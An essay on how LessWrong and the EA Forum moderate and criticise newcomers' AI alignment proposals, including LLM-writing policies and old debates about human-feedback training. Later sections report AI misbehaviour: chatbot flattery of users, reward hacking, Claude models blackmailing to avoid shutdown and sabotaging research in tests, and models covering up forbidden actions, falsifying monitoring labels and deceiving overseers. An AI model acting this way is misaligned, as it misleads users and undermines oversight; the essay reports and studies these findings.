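- It is an off-topic copy of something from the author's blog.
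- It is gratuitously offensive.

A moderator can apply most of these without finding a counterexample to the proposal. Some mainly save moderators' time. Raemon, for example, didn't want fiction from new users because he couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a story was any good and had no time to finish them all.

A reader of the April announcement worried that moderators would treat dissent as ignorance. The reader thought it reasonable to turn away someone who asks why people can't just unplug a dangerous computer, since the site had discussed this at length. But the reader wanted newcomers to know they could challenge basic assumptions. In their draft guidance, the moderators said they tried not to reject a post merely because they disagreed with it, and they advised critics of a popular view to address the reasons people hold it.

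The moderators also disagreed among themselves. They approved one newcomer's alignment post but noted publicly that it was on the edge of what they would accept and that some of them might have rejected it. They called the post a decent start that didn't engage with the hard parts of the problem.

### Why growth produces more mistakes

One moderator described the job as sorting submissions into two piles with imperfect judgement, and accepted that being stricter would mean wrongly rejecting more good posts. The moderator thought the right level of strictness depended on the volume of submissions. LessWrong could absorb a few bad posts, but if ten times as many newcomers arrived, it might have to reject many good posts to avoid being overwhelmed by bad ones.

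The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as submissions increase. It assumes that moderators accept 90 per cent of good submissions and reject 90 per cent of bad ones, except in the last row, where stricter moderators reject 98 per cent of bad submissions but accept only 70 per cent of good ones.

| Submissions in a month | Good ones rejected | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of what readers see |
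|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good, 50 bad | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 500 good, 500 bad | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 good, 900 bad | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 good, 900 bad, stricter moderators | 30 | 18 | 20% |

In the second row, the moderators are as accurate as before but make ten times as many mistakes. In the third row, the newcomers are also worse on average, which LessWrong's moderators feared would happen as AI became a mainstream subject. Half of what readers see is then bad, although the moderators are as careful as before.

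Stricter moderation solves most of this problem, but the site loses 30 good submissions instead of 10. The moderators' overall accuracy still rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, so accuracy alone doesn't show the loss of 20 more good submissions.

The moderators decided to reject clear failures and to keep approving and downvoting posts they were less sure about. The public log was meant to let readers find wrong rejections, but that only works if someone reads it. One reader who tried reported sore eyes and more respect for the moderators. They found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night, along with a lot of fiction and beginners' questions.

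The log also can't include posts people decided not to submit. LessWrong's message to new users compared a first post to a university application, and one reader said this would have made them put off posting for too long. Raemon shared the worry, because the people who read such warnings most carefully may also write the best posts. After a week he saw no obvious fall in the number of submissions. But that number could stay the same even if careful writers were holding back, if enough careless ones replaced them.

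### Eleven rejected posts

Web searches returned eleven rejected LessWrong posts, at least six of them about alignment or AI safety. This is a convenience sample, so the full log may look different. The table counts the reasons that moderators or their software gave, and some posts had more than one.

| Reason given | Posts |
|---|---|
| An LLM wrote the text, or the author relied heavily on one | 7 |
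| Too poor or too introductory for a post about AI | 4 |
| Below the general standard for new users | 3 |
| Difficult to evaluate | 2 |
| Mostly a link to work published elsewhere | 1 |
| Fiction or poetry | 1 |

LLM use is by far the most common of these reasons. None of them identifies a substantive error in a proposal. Unfamiliarity with earlier discussion comes up only in the second row, where the standard notice suggests reading more of the existing material.

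*A Plain-Text Reasoning Kernel for Alignment Research*, a typical example, offers a text file that is supposed to make any language model's reasoning interpretable and easy to export. Moderators rejected it for relying on an LLM and for being difficult to evaluate. They also rejected *Ok/OR; Supra Causal Non-Linear Reality Authorship, The real Roko’s Basilisk as torture*, which describes someone offering the universe a deal in January 1991, partly because they considered it fiction.

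Another author reported that a short set of instructions reduced a small language model's harmful answers to 400 hostile prompts from a little over half to under 2 per cent. LessWrong's software rejected the post for LLM use. The result may well be wrong, but the rejection isn't evidence either way, because the software screens for machine-written prose and doesn't check experiments.

The log therefore can't supply the count that Raemon's list of common errors lacked. It shows that many newcomers submit text that seems to come from a chatbot, but not how many of them also propose a goal that is too simple or forget that an AI might deceive its overseers.

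### Why chatbots praise bad ideas

In spring 2025 a moderator said LessWrong was receiving four or five LLM-written posts a day. A moderator later said it was about a dozen a day and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. Skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes a day, or 25 to 75 seconds per post. Nobody can follow a long argument in that time, so the moderators have to rely heavily on style.

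Many of these authors sincerely believed they had discovered something. In 2025, LessWrong's team commissioned an essay to explain to them what had probably happened. Learning to predict how a text will continue makes a language model very good at guessing what kind of person wrote it. After further training on people's ratings, the chatbot can infer what a user hopes to hear and say it. If someone writes like a researcher close to a great discovery, it replies as an admiring assistant would.

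A chatbot's praise is not evidence that an idea is good if the chatbot praises good and bad ideas equally often. If one alignment idea in 100 is good, an idea that such a chatbot praises still has only a 1 per cent chance of being good. A user could tell it to be "brutally honest", and it might then praise only 5 per cent of ideas, but its praise would be no more informative if it still praised good and bad ideas at the same rate.

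eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, describes the signs that someone has been misled in this way. The conversation has usually been long, or the chatbot remembers earlier ones. The author has published no peer-reviewed work in the field, and the theory often contains words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence".

As a quick test, eggsyntax recommends giving the idea to a different chatbot with its memory turned off, without saying whose idea it is. The author should decide beforehand how seriously to take the answer, and shouldn't show a critical answer to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. The next step is to state a falsifiable hypothesis and test it with an experiment.

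The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that a lot of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment. He would instead ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the work to make the idea useful to other researchers. eggsyntax mostly agreed but feared that anyone fooled by a chatbot would treat an exception as permission to skip the test. Steiner's questions suit many alignment proposals better, since nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. An author can still find out how critics answered similar proposals and explain why the new one avoids the same objections.

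The essay also warns against dismissing an idea just because an LLM helped produce it, because whether an idea is right depends on its content. A moderator with a minute to spend on each post can't apply this principle well, and LessWrong's rules have moved in the opposite direction.

### What the forums now require

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025) allows established users to use an LLM as an assistant, but they must add significant value of their own, check every claim and vouch for the result. As a rough guide, they should spend at least one minute per 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post. They must also avoid the typical style of a chatbot. First-time writers may not use any LLM text.

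The policy normally requires AI agents to have a human co-author who takes responsibility for the post. An agent may post alone if it has information that few people know and has thought carefully about why publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

A year later, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* admitted that the style rule had in effect banned LLM writing. Moderators had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Since newcomers write many of the informal proposals on the site, the rule had affected them most.

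Under the new rules, anyone who includes text that an LLM wrote or substantially revised must put it in a labelled block. Authors don't have to label light edits, computer code, or facts and arguments that they found with an LLM's help and wrote up themselves. Software now scans established users' posts as well as newcomers' and rejects those that score too high for unlabelled LLM text. The moderators also lowered the score that triggers a rejection. Labelling doesn't help a newcomer much, because the moderators are still unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly LLM text.

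The main justification is that readers want to know what the author thinks. If someone writes "I'm confident that this training method would make an AI honest", a critic can ask why. But if a chatbot wrote the sentence, the author may reread it and find they aren't confident at all. This matters a great deal for alignment proposals, because critics find errors through exchanges that require the author to explain what the proposal means and try to repair it.

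The EA Forum chose a milder approach. It first asked authors to disclose their use of LLMs, but some who had hardly used one disclosed it anyway, while others whose text was mostly machine-written claimed to have edited it heavily. In July 2026 it replaced these statements with automatic labels. A commercial detector called Pangram scans each post, and the forum marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unmarked. Authors can dispute a label. The moderators had found Pangram remarkably accurate, but they used broad categories to avoid relying on exact scores. They expect to miss some posts that contain a little AI writing.

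Readers decide whether to open a labelled post. One regular reader complained that low-effort AI posts made it hard to find the posts by newcomers that they wanted to read, and asked the forum to delete the low-effort ones. Another answered that votes would keep poor posts out of sight.

Published proposals may still get no discussion. One EA Forum author suggested aligning AI by making its growing abilities depend on people, and said Claude Opus had put the idea into academic language. The author asked experts to find what was missing, but the post had a score of −3 and no comments, so the author learned no more about what was missing than they would have from a standard LessWrong rejection.

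### Complaints about judging by style

Some critics of these rules say that a post's style is a poor measure of its quality. An author can avoid a label by rewriting a chatbot's mistaken argument by hand, while someone who spends hours checking and revising a draft with a chatbot can still get one. A LessWrong commenter asked why a post written entirely by AI should be unwelcome if it was as valuable as a human one.

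One moderator replied that the LLM posts people submitted were much worse on average than the human ones. Readers could also get similar text from a chatbot, tailored to their own questions. Raemon thought some LLM posts were about as good as the bottom quarter of what LessWrong already published, but he considered that below the standard the site should aim for. He wanted LLM posts to match at least the top half before he would welcome them.

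The moderators can compare only the LLM posts they recognise, though, and may miss the best ones. One user said he posted an LLM-written essay as an experiment in March 2023 and received some upvotes. This single case shows that such a post could get past readers, although the upvotes don't show that the essay was good.

Judging by style can also let errors through, as happened with an essay on solar storms. Its author had used LLMs for research, and the moderators featured it. A reader later showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator then conceded that the essay probably contained more errors than he would have liked, but still thought its main point was sound. The 2026 rules wouldn't have prevented this, because they don't require a label for LLM-assisted research if a person writes it up.

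Another objection concerns research done mostly by AI. One LessWrong user argued that the site was forcing people both to produce good automated alignment research and to persuade readers to look at it despite the label. The people who are best at the first may not be good at the second, so they may take their work elsewhere. A moderator responded by asking the user to look through the rejected posts. This is a fair reply about the average submission, but the user was worried about the rare good one, which a moderator who spends a minute on each post could easily miss.

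One non-native English speaker objected that the policy could exclude good ideas from other cultures. They wrote that their ideas were entirely their own, but that they used LLMs to check grammar and technical terms and couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look machine-written. A moderator agreed that the rule affected people unequally, which he called sad. But he said that many readers give up on LLM prose whatever the reason for it, and that moderators had no practical way to allow it for some authors and forbid it for others. When someone asked about mental disabilities, they were also told that there would be no exceptions, because investigating each claim would take too long.

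One non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint, saying they would rather risk grammatical errors or ask a person to read a draft. The essay that LessWrong commissioned gives similar advice, on the grounds that broken English now puts readers off less than chatbot prose does. LessWrong's current rules also allow authors to ask a chatbot to point out mistakes without rewriting anything.

Established authors have also worried that the rules on LLM writing would apply to them. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, dictates rough drafts, has an LLM tidy them up and then edits the result. He thought the 2026 rules as written would have required him to label several of his widely read posts as LLM output. The moderators replied that this kind of editing was fine and that all four posts he had linked to scored zero on their detector. Nanda could settle the matter publicly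 with the people who wrote the rules, but a newcomer who works the same way would have to appeal after being rejected.

Some authors whose posts were rejected as LLM-written may not have used an LLM. In the comments on the commissioned essay, one person said that LessWrong had rejected a friend's post for this reason although the friend had "absolutely" not used one, then admitted to being the friend. Readers can't check this claim from the thread, and nobody has published a count of mistaken rejections.

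According to the notice above Ethoshift's rejected post, *Why user-side expectations may shape AI coherence more than alignment theory*, authors in this position can message the moderators and try to convince them that they are real people. Even then, the moderators may not publish the post. The notice also warns that people who develop their ideas in long conversations with LLMs, and whose posts LessWrong has rejected, are unlikely to win approval for posts on subjects such as AI or philosophy. It suggests that they try again with a much narrower topic.

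## Did criticism teach newcomers and stop old errors from returning?

When LessWrong rejects a newcomer's post, the newcomer usually learns that it fell below the site's standard, but not where the proposal would fail. To teach newcomers where proposals fail more directly, some researchers and volunteers ran exercises in which newcomers attacked their own plans, and collected old mistakes where people could look them up.

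### Practice at breaking your own plan

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), Wentworth guessed from what he called very limited data that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. His own first idea was a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants while trying to help them. He had already spent about five years on related problems, which he thought had saved him only three or four years.

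He expected people to improve faster if they looked for problems in their own plans. In summer 2022 he tried this with about a dozen people in MATS, a programme in which established researchers train newcomers. His "very tentative and subjective" impression was that it saved the median participant about three years.

Wentworth recommended two exercises. One was builder and breaker, which ARC used in its contest. The other was the Alignment Game Tree, in which his participants proposed strategies, found ways they could fail, and patched them. In *MATS Models*, he asked groups to attack the patches too and, when the tree got too big to manage, to look for problems that turned up on many branches.

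One group's shared document, *Alignment Game Tree*, starts with a proposal to have one model learn human values from the world and use it to reward a second. Below the proposal, the group asked how anyone would know that the first model had learned those values properly, and whether the second would generalise to superhuman intelligence.

A participant in a later round of the programme wrote in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that playing the game quickly required already knowing many proposals and their weaknesses. Sophia, who organised a local session after trying the game at a conference, also warned that it might not work as well for people without a basic understanding of AI safety. Complete beginners may therefore get the least from it.

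Wentworth's participants also spent two days learning to predict his objections, in an exercise called "train a shoulder John", and a third day learning to predict Yudkowsky's.

The three-year estimate is weak evidence that any of this worked, because Wentworth had no comparison group. If the programme admitted people who were already two years ahead of the typical newcomer, it added only one of the three years. He also judged participants by the quality of their project ideas, after teaching them to predict what he would object to. Someone could have impressed him by learning his tastes without getting better at alignment. In a fairer test, outside judges would compare project ideas from participants and from similar applicants who didn't get a place, without knowing which group each idea came from.

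Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that he had no idea whether the workshops taught the skills in a lasting way, though people told him that doing the workshops once was valuable.

### Imitating a famous critic

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, warned about the "shoulder" exercises in the comments on Wentworth's post. He wrote that alignment research had probably suffered, on average, from too many people training their "shoulder Eliezers". The imagined Yudkowsky pushes them to think with a crude version of the basic concepts the real one uses to divide up the problem. Kulveit thought perhaps the most important part of the exercise was keeping the imagined adviser at a distance from one's own thinking.

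Wentworth replied that he had chosen the "shoulder adviser" framing for this purpose. He thought it had worked, because in several conversations he had disagreed with a participant who then said, "yup, that's what my John model said". The participant could evidently predict Wentworth's opinion without sharing it. But Wentworth conceded that this wasn't quite direct evidence that participants had kept their own concepts. People can reject a critic's conclusion and still think in his terms. For example, someone who argues against Yudkowsky that a capped utility function would be safe still assumes that an advanced AI will have a utility function.

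Akash and Larsen listed a related trap, that newcomers rarely challenge the ideas and frames of authority figures. Their example was the division of the problem into "outer alignment", choosing the right goal for training, and "inner alignment", getting the trained system to adopt it. Newcomers hear of this division and start working on one half without realising that the division is only one model of the problem. This is a natural thing to do. The game tree document also takes the division for granted when one of its objections to the two-model proposal is that it "does not solve inner alignment by itself", though that may well be true.

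The later MATS round may have made such borrowing more likely. Before playing the game tree a second time, participants were supposed to look at Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* or Wentworth's "Why Not Just..." posts. They then asked which failures kept appearing across proposals, and if they named the ones they had just read about, their answers would hardly be independent confirmation.

Radford Neal, a commenter on Wentworth's post, raised a different concern, that newcomers might drop an idea because a more experienced person made a bad objection to it. Someone used to hearing ideas dismissed is less likely to notice that an objection is bad. Neal thought it was easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor.

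Wentworth replied that he gave participants very little feedback on their ideas, except during the few days when they were learning to predict him, because he didn't want them to defer to his judgement. He preferred people to practise with peers and learn to find flaws themselves. This answers much of Neal's objection, though peers who have all read the same critics may dismiss the same good ideas.

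MIRI tried another safeguard in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which invited the public to criticise OpenAI's alignment plan. It asked readers to work out their own criticisms and to flag any points they had heard from MIRI people. These labels let a reader distinguish ten people who found a flaw independently from ten who repeated it. Wentworth responded by linking to three essays he had already written, including *Godzilla Strategies*.

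### Lists of known mistakes

Wentworth could reuse his old criticism because he remembered writing it, but a newcomer doesn't know what to search for. Even so, he thought people's first ideas, though still bad, were somewhat better than those from before Yudkowsky's early LessWrong posts. Nobody has sorted first proposals from both periods in a way that could confirm this.

An amateur started *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* to make old mistakes easier to find, and invited readers to use the comments as a temporary list. Only one comment named a familiar bad idea, keeping the AI in a "box", and explained why it fails. Another reader said they had posted an idea a few days earlier that was close to the amateur's own, a "Golden AI Rule" that AI will only be as good to us as we are to each other.

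Some readers doubted that a list would help. One wrote that most bad ideas come from people who don't understand the problem well enough to know what a solution would look like, and that sharing more uninformed guesses won't fix this. Another suggested a set of questions that every proposal must answer, such as how it handles an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to rebel. These questions might be more useful than a list because authors can apply them to new ideas.

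The volunteers behind Stampy, led by the video maker Rob Miles, said they might hold an event for presenting alignment ideas and keep the results in a database. They provisionally called it "Big Wheel Of Cheese Day". The thread has no later news of the event.

Pages that answer beginners' questions fared better. In the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, people could ask about anything without looking for the answer first, and the organiser hoped the replies would double as a reference. Questions and answers from a later series, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]*, went to the Stampy volunteers for AISafety.info. At the time, the site was still recruiting editors and wasn't ready to be shared widely. By 2023, LessWrong's moderators had heard it recommended as reading for newcomers.

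*Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* is organised around questions a newcomer might ask, such as why we can't just turn the AI off if it misbehaves, or avoid giving it a body, so people can recognise their own idea without knowing its technical name. But the site is useful only where volunteers have written an answer. One forum commenter looked there for an argument that AIs will adopt the wrong goals by default, and found none. It is also hard to tell how often the pages work, because someone who reads an answer and drops an idea leaves no record of it on a forum.

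### A website for criticising plans

In 2023 a small team led by Kabir Kumar launched a site devoted to alignment plans and their flaws. In the launch post, *AI-Plans.com*, the team called AISafety.info excellent but not yet an easy way to learn about specific plans. An author submitting a new version of a plan to the new site could select the criticisms they thought they had solved. The others would carry over automatically, so an author couldn't remove an objection just by reposting the plan.

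Ruby, a LessWrong team member, liked the idea but predicted that many authors would think the criticisms missed the point. Ruby had heard from at least one person that understanding one of Paul Christiano's plans took many hours of talking to him. Kumar replied that a serious plan should be clear to a reader, and that critics could point out a lack of clarity as a flaw.

In a funding request, AI-Plans reported over 100 plans and over 150 critiques by January 2024, or about one and a half critiques per plan. Users voted on the critiques, and a plan's score was the total for its strengths minus the total for its weaknesses. A plan could therefore rank higher by going unread than by being critiqued. For example, a plan with 12 points for strengths and 20 for weaknesses would score −8, while a plan nobody had read would score 0.

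The site also held critique-a-thons, contests that offered prizes for posting the strengths and weaknesses of published plans. AI-Plans had earlier reported over 40 submissions to the first and over 70 to the second. For the December 2023 contest, the organisers removed the critics' names before sending their work to the judges, and published the scores in *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*. The table gives the scores out of 10 for two critiques of the same paper, on using a weak model to train a stronger one. Soares gave an overall rating, and the other judges scored accuracy.

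| Judge | Momom2 and AIPanic | Tetraspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | 9 | – |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | 7 | 4.5 |
| Nate Soares | 2 | 3 |
| Anonymous | 4 | 2 |

The judges disagreed even about which critique was better. Soares thought the one by Momom2 and AIPanic was superficial because it didn't ask how the method would help with the problems that could kill everyone. Tetraspace applied an old lesson to a new paper, raising the same worry as the two reporters in the ELK contest, that training might produce a model that flatters its supervisor instead of an honest one. Soares considered this slightly closer to the key issues, but the anonymous judge thought the paper's results were substantial evidence against that worry, since the strong model hadn't simply copied the weak one's errors.

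Newcomers can evidently learn a standard objection well enough to use it on new work. Teaching them to recognize when the objection no longer applies is harder, especially if experts disagree.

The project then moved away from criticism. In January and February 2025 it ran a hackathon on testing AI systems, announced in *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*. A research programme followed, announced in *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*. That announcement quotes a participant in another AI-Plans hackathon whose team turned its project into an accepted workshop paper. In *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, Kumar has since described the main work as courses that help companies' lawyers sue AI companies and negotiate contracts with them, and said alignment research had become "a much lower priority".

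### Authors who changed their minds

The Golden Rule proposal's author found a flaw in it himself after a reader told him to try breaking it. The rule required the AI to imagine a more powerful agent, but an AI that could work out how a much cleverer agent thinks would already have to be that clever. If the AI ignored the details of the other agent's thinking, that left only a general moral principle, and he was "back where we started", trying to put ethics into a machine.

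Steve Byrnes revised his own proposal in 2019, six years before he criticised Silver and Sutton's. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict missing pieces of data from the internet but has no concept of itself. People might ask it how somebody will most likely discover a cure for cancer in the next ten years, then try that cure. Byrnes argued that the system wouldn't manipulate anyone or try to preserve itself, because it wouldn't know that it existed.

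Byrnes had suggested that a program lacks self-awareness if it takes an input, does a deterministic computation and gives an output. A critic pointed out that a conventional reinforcement learning agent, Byrnes's own example of a self-aware system, can also be a deterministic program. The critic's main objection was that knowing you affect the world helps you predict it. A system that gets better at prediction might therefore learn about itself whether or not its designers wanted it to.

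Byrnes first replied that part of the criticism missed the point. After thinking further, he told the critic "you're right" about one example, corrected it in the post, and marked his test for self-unawareness there as wrong. He kept the overall aim. The critic agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe if anyone could build it, but didn't see how to build one. Byrnes said he would look for a more rigorous version, if one existed.

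Nicholas Kross wrote under Wentworth's post that two in-person conversations had turned them away from some "bad ideas" and towards studying the key problems in more depth. In one, at a conference, somebody went through the "shoulder John" exercise with them. The other was a chance meeting with Yudkowsky. Kross concluded that the "bad ideas" had been research topics rather than ideas, as Hubinger had said of newcomers' suggestions in general.

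Three cases can't show how often criticism changes minds. Two of these authors had asked for feedback, and people who give up an idea quietly are much harder to find. But each author learned something more specific than that the idea was bad. Byrnes, for instance, could correct his post because the critic had identified which examples didn't work.

### Authors who got no answer

Authors can't learn this way if nobody replies, as happened with *Wireheading as containment* and the EA Forum proposal that Claude Opus had put into academic language. Kumar suggested that plainly good posts on LessWrong may attract weak objections or no comments because it is easier to write a useful comment that disagrees with a post than one that agrees. But another user looked through 10 to 20 of his own top-voted comments and found that more than half didn't meaningfully disagree with the post. Even if Kumar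 is right about some posts, an author who gets no comments can't tell whether readers found nothing wrong or never opened the page.

A commenter on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* had been using a chatbot to help develop a theory that combined several fields, and felt "crushed and humiliated" on recognising the essay's warning signs. The commenter kept working on the theory and wrote to experts about it. None replied, and posting the theory publicly seemed risky in case it was good, so the commenter decided to write it up for peer review, expecting that reviewers would at least have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it.

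## What did forum critics wrongly reject or fail to notice?

For years, critics considered it naive to train an AI on people's reactions or to tell it in ordinary language how to behave. AI companies now rely on both methods, so newcomers who drop an idea because critics dismissed it may be dropping a good one.

### Training on human feedback

In 2001, Bill Hibbard published a plan for building machines that love people. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the results into more powerful machines to reward them for making people happy.

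On August 24, 2008, Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He wrote that to make AI safe, "you have to step outside the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data".

His argument is partly about counting. Suppose objects differ only in whether they have a curved mouth, whether they are alive and whether they are bigger than a coin. Then there are 2³ = 8 kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If people label four of the kinds, 2⁴ = 16 of those sortings still fit every label. Some of the 16 put microscopic smiley faces among the smiles, and more photographs of the same four kinds won't rule out those sortings.

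Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a machine that recognises expressions better than people do, and that such a machine wouldn't mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one type of neural network.

Hibbard was right about recognition, since current models easily distinguish a smiling person from a drawing of one. The counting argument shows that many concepts fit the labels, but not which of them a system will learn.

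Chatbot developers now use something close to Hibbard's plan. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its scores become the chatbot's reward. In September 2022 Wentworth still counted training on human feedback among newcomers' bad ideas. Less than three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way.

In this method, the counterpart to Yudkowsky's smiley faces is nonsense that happens to get a high score. Developers usually guard against it by penalising the chatbot for drifting from the model they started with. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal chatbot's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

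Suppose a helpful answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent and scores 5, while a nonsense answer starts at one in a trillion but scores 10. With β = 1, the helpful answer ends up about 670 million times as likely as the nonsense. With β = 0.1, the nonsense ends up about 50 billion times as likely as the helpful answer. This happens in practice. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes models that print a word such as "bean" over and over when developers push too hard for a high score.

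Critics were wrong to dismiss human feedback as a way to get useful behaviour. But Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence, and Wentworth was looking for something that would work on AI far more capable than ChatGPT, so neither claim has had a proper test.

The rejection wasn't unanimous, either. Christiano recalled in a later discussion that by 2017 he expected human feedback to work pretty well with language models. He said his public writing from the time doesn't show this clearly, so a newcomer who read only the forums could easily have missed it.

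### Telling the AI in plain language

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes two old dismissals of plain-language instruction. In 2013 Rob Bensinger considered the idea of telling a young AI to replace its values with good ones once it was clever enough to understand what "good" means. He objected that the instruction "has to actually be coded in to the AI", and that there is "no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean".

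Nate Soares, also of MIRI, phrased the question in a 2017 talk as "Why not just tell the AI system to (insert intuitive moral precept here)?" He answered that "precision is a virtue in real-world safety-critical software systems". But he also thought that the better an AI was at learning values, the less precisely people would have to describe them.

Both men imagined that designers would write the goal first and the AI would learn what words mean later. Language models learn what words mean first, so designers can use a word such as "honesty" in the goal and avoid some of the work Bensinger thought a programmer would have to do.

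Anthropic and OpenAI have both been relying less on lists, although critics had expected plain-language goals to turn into endless lists of special cases. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) announced a long training document written in ordinary English. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its own guidance around five values, such as honesty and care, and retired many detailed style rules, because it reasoned that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out.

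*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such text on older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

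| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

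The examples in the second row all show the AI doing the right thing, but they helped much less than examples that also gave reasons. The advice in the last row was the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

A Claude model produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The constitution was therefore much more than a goal stated in English, but people first had to turn it into thousands of carefully revised examples.

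In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't designed to be about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model without this training responded to the test as if it were the start of a dramatic story, and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

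### Where the critics had a point

The same experiments support an old worry that safe behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new conditions. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its human-feedback data for safe behaviour consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough for chatbots, but not for agents that use software tools to act on their own.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test also gave misleading results, because it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

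In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from July 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

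OpenAI ran into similar trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. The tests caught these problems, but OpenAI's training had still produced a model it wasn't willing to release.

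A model that covers up a forbidden action presumably knows that the action is forbidden, so these failures don't look much like a genie taking a wish too literally. Someone can therefore be pleased with current models and still expect trouble. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones.

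### Did critics expect AI to misunderstand people?

By 2023 GPT-4 was following instructions sensibly and giving reasonable answers to moral questions. Some people concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been wrong to expect AI to misunderstand human values. His colleagues replied that they had never expected this and had only doubted that an AI would care about those values.

Barnett argued on October 5, 2023 that both sides were overlooking the problem of specifying values, which is separate from understanding them or caring about them. Specifying values means producing something people can use to tell good outcomes from bad. An AI that understood values perfectly could still be useless for this, because it could lie or say nothing. GPT-4 would answer, and its judgements were close to those of an ordinary person. Barnett thought this solved much of a problem that MIRI had called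 hard, so MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier. He didn't think it would make an AI care about the answers.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of human values matters, he wrote, because it makes those values harder to get into an AI's preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful parts but wouldn't bring the machine much closer. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

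One commenter then put Barnett's point in terms of program length, arguing that a full description of human values would be enormous, but a programmer could now write a single line that calls GPT and asks what is good. Another commenter objected that a line of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas designers could build a language model into the AI itself.

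Soares objected that answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person isn't enough. A powerful AI would search for the outcomes that score highest, and ordinary judgement might be badly wrong about those. A scoring model giving nonsense a high score is a small example of this.

Bensinger argued that values should be harder to instil than knowledge. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its plans fail, but an AI with bad values can be an excellent astronomer. The commenter 1a3orn replied that trainers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise wrong facts. Bensinger answered that an AI with some other goal might behave well because it had worked out that doing so served that goal, in which case the penalties would never change that goal. This is probably the most important disagreement in the thread, and GPT-4's good answers are compatible with both positions.

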